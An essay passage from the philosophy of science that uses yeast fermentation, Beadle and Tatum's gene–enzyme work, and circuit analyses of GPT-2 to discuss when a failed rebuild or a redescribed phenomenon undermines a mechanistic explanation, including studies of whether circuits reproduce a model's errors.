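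If someone attributed the timekeeping to lamp C and built only that lamp, the rebuild would fail, and the failure would correctly count against their account. But a rebuild that copied all three rules and their connections would produce the rhythm. A rebuild can therefore succeed even when nobody can localise the phenomenon in a part, as long as the account describes the organisation. This seems close to Bechtel and Richardson's position, since they put "emergent" in quotation marks and place the chapter in a part of the book called "Emergent Mechanism". In the introduction to the 2010 edition, they mention biological networks with extensive feedback as cases where decomposition may fail.

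Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero drew a stronger conclusion in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* (2013). They argue that localisation and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both. Philosophers must then either broaden the definition of mechanistic explanation to cover these cases or admit that some good explanations in biology aren't mechanistic.

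Hochstein reports in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that Silberstein later developed the argument. Silberstein describes the brain as an overlay of networks whose large-scale features constrain what their parts do. Many different arrangements of neurons and chemicals can produce the same large-scale features, so a list of parts can miss what matters. He also warns that if mechanists drop the requirement to decompose and localise, nearly any causal explanation will count as mechanistic, and the label will mean very little.

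Hochstein replies that decomposition and localisation are methods for studying mechanisms, not features of them: "Mechanisms in the world do not decompose themselves". A part may be spread through a system or do different things in different contexts. Mechanists have also never claimed that the behaviour of a whole follows from its parts in isolation, because their account has always included how the parts are organised. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel argues that the parts of a system with feedback need only enough independence for researchers to say what each one does, and that the interactions can then be added. Other defenders of mechanism accept that localisation and decomposition are essential, but deny that sensitivity to context rules them out.

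Hochstein is right that decomposing is something researchers do. But whether a system *can* be decomposed into a few parts with stable operations is a fact about the system, and Silberstein can restate his objection in those terms. Hochstein's reply is also of limited help to someone whose rebuild has failed, because a builder has to know what a part is distributed over, not just that it is distributed. Requiring that detail does help with the worry about triviality, since an account specific enough to build from can fail and so isn't trivially true.

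The dispute also matters for experiments on real brains. In *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, Bechtel describes critics who deny that brain regions specialise in particular operations and who think a science that refers to such localised operations is misguided. If they're right, restoring a lost ability would usually require putting back large parts of the brain together rather than one region at a time.

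### How large a shortfall an idealisation allows

Scientists often leave things out of an explanation deliberately, so we should expect a rebuild based on it to fall somewhat short. Hochstein writes that David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed that a model explains more, other things being equal, when more of its variables correspond to the relevant parts and causes. Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that some models in neuroscience explain by leaving the mechanism out. For example, a model may show that a certain arrangement of neurons is an efficient way to encode information. Rebuilding would be the wrong test for such a model, because the model explains why the arrangement is useful and isn't meant to list the parts that produce it.

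For accounts that do list parts, no single percentage error separates an idealisation from a failure. The textbook formula for a pendulum assumes small swings. A pendulum released 10° from vertical takes about 0.2% longer per swing than the formula predicts, and one released from 60° takes about 7% longer. A 7% error at 60° is therefore no reason to doubt the formula as an idealisation, but a 7% error at 10° would mean that something else was wrong.

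The same test applies to a circuit. If the account deliberately leaves out the components that handle rare names, the circuit should do worse than the network on sentences with rare names and about as well on the others. If it falls short equally on all sentences, the omission doesn't explain the shortfall. An average score can't distinguish these two cases, so researchers need to say in advance where they expect the circuit to fail and by roughly how much.

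Hochstein also argues that one explanation may need several models, because each must simplify differently to represent a different feature of the mechanism. But a builder needs a single consistent set of instructions. If a rebuild based on one of these models fails, that model isn't enough by itself, but the explanation it belongs to may still be sound.

### Putting components back one at a time

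The best way to find out why a rebuild failed is to restore what it left out, one component at a time, and see what helps. Harden and Young did something similar when they recombined their fractions of yeast juice.

Suppose a circuit scores 40%, and restoring one omitted head raises the score to 85%. The researcher should repeat the test with that head's output from an unrelated sentence. If the score falls back to about 40%, the head was supplying information about the original sentence, and the account probably left out a part. If the score stays at 85%, the circuit needed only the kind of signal the head always provides, which looks more like a background condition than a missing part. The researcher should also restore other heads in turn. If nearly all of them raise the score to 85%, the first head isn't special, and the ablation probably damaged the circuit.

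| What restores the behaviour | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| One component, only with its output for the same input | The account lacks a part |
| One component, even with its output for an unrelated input | The rebuild lacked a background condition |
| Almost any component, even with outputs for unrelated inputs | Ablation damaged the rebuild |
| Many components, each a little, only with outputs for the same input | The information is widely spread, and decomposition may be failing |
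| No single component, but a particular pair | The two missing parts depend on each other |

These patterns are evidence rather than proof, and real results will often be mixed. The pattern in the last row is also easy to miss, because neither component in the pair appears to help when restored alone. With 100 omitted components, there are 4,950 pairs to try and far more groups of three.

The kind of damage also affects how specific a rescue looks. Li and Janson showed this in a larger version of GPT-2, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They disrupted the words that name the subject, restored some of the network's original activations, and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. They compared adding random noise, the usual way to disrupt the subject, with replacing the subject with an optimal constant.

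When the researchers used noise, restoring almost anything helped slightly. The best group of five neighbouring attention layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability at the last token, and groups in the middle of the network recovered 7.0% on average. With the optimal constant, the best group recovered 42.6% and the middle groups recovered only 1.7% on average. Someone who had seen only the noise results might have concluded that many layers share the job, but a few layers about two-thirds of the way through the network mattered far more than the rest at that position.

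Researchers can always get a neural network to work again by restoring everything, because the original parts are intact, so they learn from how little they have to restore. A biochemist, however, may put back every ingredient and still not get the system to work, as with yeast juice whose enzymes have already broken down, and must then find a gentler way to prepare the parts.

### When a bad rebuild becomes an excuse

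Blaming the rebuild is reasonable when it leads to a new test. When astronomers found that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted, they proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody could confirm the planet they proposed. *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery* notes that scientists knew about Mercury's irregularity but largely ignored it until the theory of relativity. Both explanations protected Newton's theory, but only the first passed a test of its own.

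The chemists who blamed Lüdersdorff's long grinding for his failure also had a testable reply, since it implied that quicker grinding might work. They were right, but the evidence took another fifty years to arrive. Until then, the failed experiment was weak evidence against their view and did nothing to support it.

A researcher whose circuit scores 40% can likewise blame the ablation. If the ablation is at fault, the score should rise with optimal constants or a normal divisor, and restoring almost any component should improve it. If the score stays near 40% under both changes, and only restoring one head raises it to 85%, blaming the ablation is an excuse. The researcher can add that head to the circuit, but the result is a new explanation, which needs testing on sentences that weren't used to find the head. If every new set of sentences requires another addition, the circuit will keep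 growing towards the full network, which passes every test of this kind without explaining anything.

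## How the description of the phenomenon decides the result

A rebuild passes or fails only relative to a description of what it should reproduce. Buchner's yeast juice passes if the phenomenon is fermentation without living cells, but fails badly if the phenomenon is fermentation at the rate of living yeast. Scientists sometimes change the description as they work.

*Discovering Complexity* has a chapter about such changes, "Reconstituting the Phenomena". Reconstituting a phenomenon means redescribing what an account has to explain. Unlike reconstituting a system, it doesn't require building anything. Bechtel and Richardson prepare for this idea in *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, where they note that scientific problems, unlike games, often lack a clear statement of what would count as a solution.

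### From eye colour to single reactions

Their case comes from biochemical genetics. In 1933 the geneticists George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi began discussing how little anyone knew about how genes act on development. In his Nobel lecture, *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora*, Beadle (1958) recalled that they chose fruit flies because geneticists understood them best. They learned to transplant an eye bud from one larva into the body of another.

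Two mutant strains, vermilion and cinnabar, have bright red eyes because they lack a brown pigment. An eye from either strain developed normally when transplanted into a normal larva, apparently because the host's tissues supplied something the eye lacked. Beadle and Ephrussi then transplanted eyes between the two mutants. If both strains lacked the same substance, both transplanted eyes should have stayed bright red. If they lacked two unrelated substances, both should have become normal. But a cinnabar eye in a vermilion larva stayed bright red, while a vermilion eye in a cinnabar larva became normal.

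They explained this with a sequence of reactions:

precursor → substance 1 → substance 2 → brown pigment

The vermilion mutation blocks the first reaction, and the cinnabar mutation blocks the second. A cinnabar larva can still make substance 1, which a vermilion eye can convert into substance 2 and then pigment. A vermilion larva makes neither substance, so it can't supply the substance 2 that a cinnabar eye needs to make pigment.

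Identifying the two substances took years. Beadle, now working with the biochemist Edward Tatum, expected most inherited traits to be just as difficult, so he and Tatum decided to "reverse the procedure". They would start with reactions that chemists already understood and look for genes that affected them.

Beadle and Tatum used the bread mould *Neurospora*, which needs only sugar, salts and the vitamin biotin because it makes its other vitamins and its amino acids itself. They irradiated spores, grew the offspring on rich food, and moved samples to the minimal diet. A strain that stopped growing could no longer make some nutrient, which they identified by adding nutrients back. Because they feared that early failures would discourage them, they prepared more than a thousand cultures before testing any. The 299th needed vitamin B6, and the 1,085th needed vitamin B1. When they crossed the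 mutants with the original strain, half the spores in each sac were mutant, as expected if a single gene was responsible.

At first, Beadle and Ephrussi wanted to explain how genes shape a visible trait during development. By the time of the mould work, the phenomenon to be explained was a gene's control of a single chemical reaction through an enzyme. Suppose a biochemist put the precursor of substance 1 in a tube with the enzyme that vermilion flies lack, and obtained substance 1. This reconstitution would fully reproduce the second phenomenon, but it would fail as an account of eye colour because it would produce no pigment.

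### Phenomena as moving targets

In *Reconstituting Phenomena* (2015), Maria Kronfeldner argues that scientists adapt phenomena to the causes they want to study. She describes the genetics case as a move *down*, from a trait to something that contributes to it. Scientists can also move *up* to something more abstract, as when they explain a difference in a trait instead of the trait itself.

Her example is human height, which depends on both genes and nutrition. Suppose that over five centuries better food raised men's average height from 167 to 177 cm and women's from 155 to 165 cm. Food explains the 10 cm rise but does not affect the 12 cm gap between men and women. A geneticist studying the gap can therefore ignore food, and a historian studying the rise can ignore the genes behind the gap. This works perfectly only because both groups grew by the same amount. If women had reached only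 163 cm, the gap would have widened to 14 cm, and food would be part of its explanation.

Researchers do something similar when they score a circuit by its logit difference. In the indirect-object test, whatever makes GPT-2 small predict a name at all raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" alike, much as better food raised both groups, so the circuit doesn't have to explain it.

Kronfeldner adds that how much someone needs to know depends on their purpose. To prevent malaria, they need to know only one necessary cause, such as a mosquito bite, but to produce it they need to know the whole set of causes that together suffice. A rebuild is an attempt to produce something, so it requires knowing the whole set, and a narrower description of the phenomenon makes that set smaller.

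Kronfeldner compares scientists who adapt their phenomena with an archer in a Jewish parable who always hits the bull's-eye because he shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow. She is fairly tolerant of this ("It's a trick, but it works") because partial explanations can be fruitful and researchers can later combine them. But she objects to people changing the phenomenon without saying so. Her example is Francis Fukuyama, who accepts that height depends on both genes and environment, then a few lines later attributes the average difference between men and women to heredity alone.

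### Errors are part of the behaviour

For a neural network, a researcher describes the phenomenon largely by choosing prompts and a score. Most scores are higher when a circuit favours the right answer, although the network itself is sometimes wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, a September 2026 preprint, Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce a network's mistakes as well as its successes.

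They first divided each set of prompts into those the full network answers correctly and those it gets wrong. They then compared the circuit's answers with the *network's* answers, rather than with the right ones:

- *correct agreement* = the share of correctly answered prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer
- *error agreement* = the share of wrongly answered prompts on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

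The circuit and the network each choose whichever answer has the highest logit from a fixed list.

The tests covered three groups of tasks. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small chooses between two names. In the docstring task, a four-layer transformer without MLPs predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, from 14 candidates. The other tasks, from the MIB benchmark, were hard science questions for three models (from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families), easier science questions for the Llama and Gemma models, and subtraction for the Llama model.

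For the indirect-object task, Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit that people had found by hand and circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. When averages filled in for the rest of the network, all four circuits had correct agreement of 97.3–99.5%. When the replacement values came from a sentence with three different names, it was 91.2–97.8%. Error agreement was much lower:

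| Circuit | Size | Errors reproduced, using averages | Errors reproduced, using another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 11.4% | 17.6% |

Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's error must give the right answer. With averages, the hand-found circuit corrected about 85% of the model's mistakes; tossing a coin would correct half. Its normalised faithfulness was still 0.956, because the model made only 884 mistakes in 100,000 test sentences. The figures imply that the circuit and the model chose the same name about 98.8% of the time. A rule that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without explaining how the model works.

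The hand-found circuit did even worse on errors with optimal ablation, which uses the constants that bring the circuit's output closest to the full model's. It reproduced nearly all the correct answers but only 10% of the errors. The constants are the same for every sentence, so they may improve the circuit on average without restoring whatever causes a particular mistake.

### Why the circuits miss errors

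The rarity of errors may explain some of the problem, since errors have little influence on a search when few of its examples contain them. But errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit for the Gemma model on the hard science questions. With 1% of the model's connections, that circuit reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. The searches also didn't simply favour correct answers, since the three automatic methods used for the indirect-object task were all designed to match the model's full set of output probabilities, including on sentences it got wrong.

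Another possibility is that errors tend to be close calls. If the top two logits are 5.1 and 5.0, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing wrong answers with correct ones that the model had preferred by about the same margin. The hand-found indirect-object circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, so the gap hardly changed. For the Llama model on the hard science questions, however, the gap disappeared. A circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, compared with 54.9% of the errors. In that case, the circuit seems to reproduce close calls less reliably whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

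A small gap can also be misleading, because a circuit can have one without being faithful to the model. The hand-found docstring circuit's gap fell from 41.3 percentage points with averages to 8.2 with values from another input, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. One automatic docstring circuit reproduced more errors (69.4%) than correct answers (65.6%), but it wasn't very faithful to either. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement on correct answers and on errors separately, for circuits of several sizes where possible.

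Increasing the weight of errors to half the total in an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. A search using 500 errors and 500 correct answers did slightly better, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

### Recovering some of the errors

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-found circuit was missing. They kept its 26 heads and searched for others to restore at particular positions in the sentence. The search penalized each addition and any loss of more than half a percentage point of correct agreement. They searched 3,574 combinations of head and position and added 63 of them to the final circuit.

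They fixed this larger circuit before testing it on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Comparable random additions reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. The researchers also tried raising the repeated name's score in the original circuit by a constant, which should produce more wrong answers whether or not it explains them. With correct agreement matched to the larger circuit's, this reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The additions therefore help the circuit make the same mistakes as the model, rather than just making it wrong more often.

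The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and Zhang and colleagues traced two ways in which the missing heads contributed to them. One involves the object in the sentence:

> "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to"

The right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney". Some of the restored heads carry information from the word "bone" to the heads that normally steer attention away from the repeated name. This changes what those heads send on, and the name movers copy the wrong name. When the researchers transferred only the changed signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 sentences.

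To test the object's influence, they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object's position with information from a version of the sentence that said "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they kept the replacement from changing the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to affect the choice largely through those heads, though it isn't clear which property of the object matters.

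The other route begins with five heads in the first layer, which change how the model represents the correct name. The ordinary name movers then pick up less of that name, and the negative name movers, which make the model less likely to output it, pick up more. Transferring only this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while the same kind of transfer at other positions reproduced none.

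This is good evidence that the original circuit leaves out influences on the model's choices. It comes from one small model, though, and 56 of the 225 errors were still missing. In another check on 5,200 new sentences, correct agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half-point limit used in the search. Zhang and colleagues also consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, because two different mechanisms can produce the same error.

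### Finding mechanisms through behaviour

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the contrast researchers often draw between mechanistic interpretability and the study of behaviour misleading at best. Researchers draw it because different algorithms can produce the same answers. But scientists usually begin their search for a mechanism by describing a phenomenon, and further observations of behaviour then limit which mechanisms are plausible. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend studying unusual cases and patterns of failure, as well as how often a model succeeds.

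They support this mainly with accounts of how scientists discover mechanisms in other fields, but the indirect-object errors are a good example from a neural network. The sentence about Sara and Courtney shows that an account which predicts "Sara" must be missing something, though it doesn't show which heads were responsible. Correct answers would have been much less useful, because the model and the incomplete circuit agree on nearly all of them.

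Williams and colleagues also argue that a network has no single true decomposition, and that the best one depends on what researchers want to understand, predict or change. The best description of a phenomenon seems to depend on their aims too. But if any aim is acceptable, someone whose circuit fails can always find a description under which it succeeds. Colaço (2020), in *Recharacterizing scientific phenomena*, notes that philosophers have paid little attention to how researchers judge whether a description of a phenomenon suits their aims.

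### Redescribing a phenomenon or rescuing an account

Redescription is easiest to trust when researchers settle on the new description before the test. Beadle insisted that the idea of one gene for each enzyme led to the mould experiments. He was recalling this many years later, and he admitted that he and Ephrussi may not have stated the idea explicitly. But the design of the experiments supports him, because looking for moulds that need one extra nutrient makes little sense without an idea like this.

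A useful redescription should also predict something new. Beadle and Tatum's redescription implied that they would find mutants missing a single reaction, and that these mutants would grow if given the product of that reaction. If none of their cultures had needed a vitamin or amino acid, that would have been evidence against the redescription.

The new description may still leave out what people wanted to know. The mould experiments did little to explain how an eye develops, which was closer to Beadle and Ephrussi's original interest. This would have been a serious fault if Beadle and Tatum had claimed to explain development, but their account of how genes control reactions could be correct and useful without explaining it.

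The original faithfulness test compared the 26-head circuit's average score with GPT-2 small's over all the sentences, including those the model got wrong. It therefore doesn't test the narrower claim that the circuit was only meant to explain the model's correct answers. The published account gives that claim some support, because it describes how the model finds the right name, which it does more than 99% of the time, but restricting the explanation to correct answers after seeing the errors is still a new proposal.

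The restriction also predicts very little, because nobody can tell whether a new sentence falls within it until the model has answered. If the model gets the sentence wrong, the defender excludes it. A better restriction would name a feature of the sentence, such as the kind of object someone gives. Researchers could then write new sentences and say in advance where the circuit should fail. They could start by replacing "bone" with "snack" in the sentence itself, to see whether the full model switches to "Sara".

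Whether too much remains unexplained depends on what the explanation is for. The original circuit is still useful for learning one way a transformer *can* identify an indirect object, but it doesn't explain why the model outputs "Courtney", because the circuit outputs "Sara". The omission would be much larger on other tasks. The Gemma model got 237 of 586 hard science questions wrong, so an account of only its correct answers would leave out about 40% of its behaviour on those questions.

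Correct answers may not be a separate phenomenon that needs its own explanation. The same process inside a network can produce both right and wrong answers, and the answer key determines which ones count as correct.

Extending the circuit, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a better response than narrowing the claim. They fixed the larger circuit in advance, and it predicted most of the model's mistakes on new sentences. But it has 89 combinations of head and position instead of 26, and they have explained only some of what the additions do.
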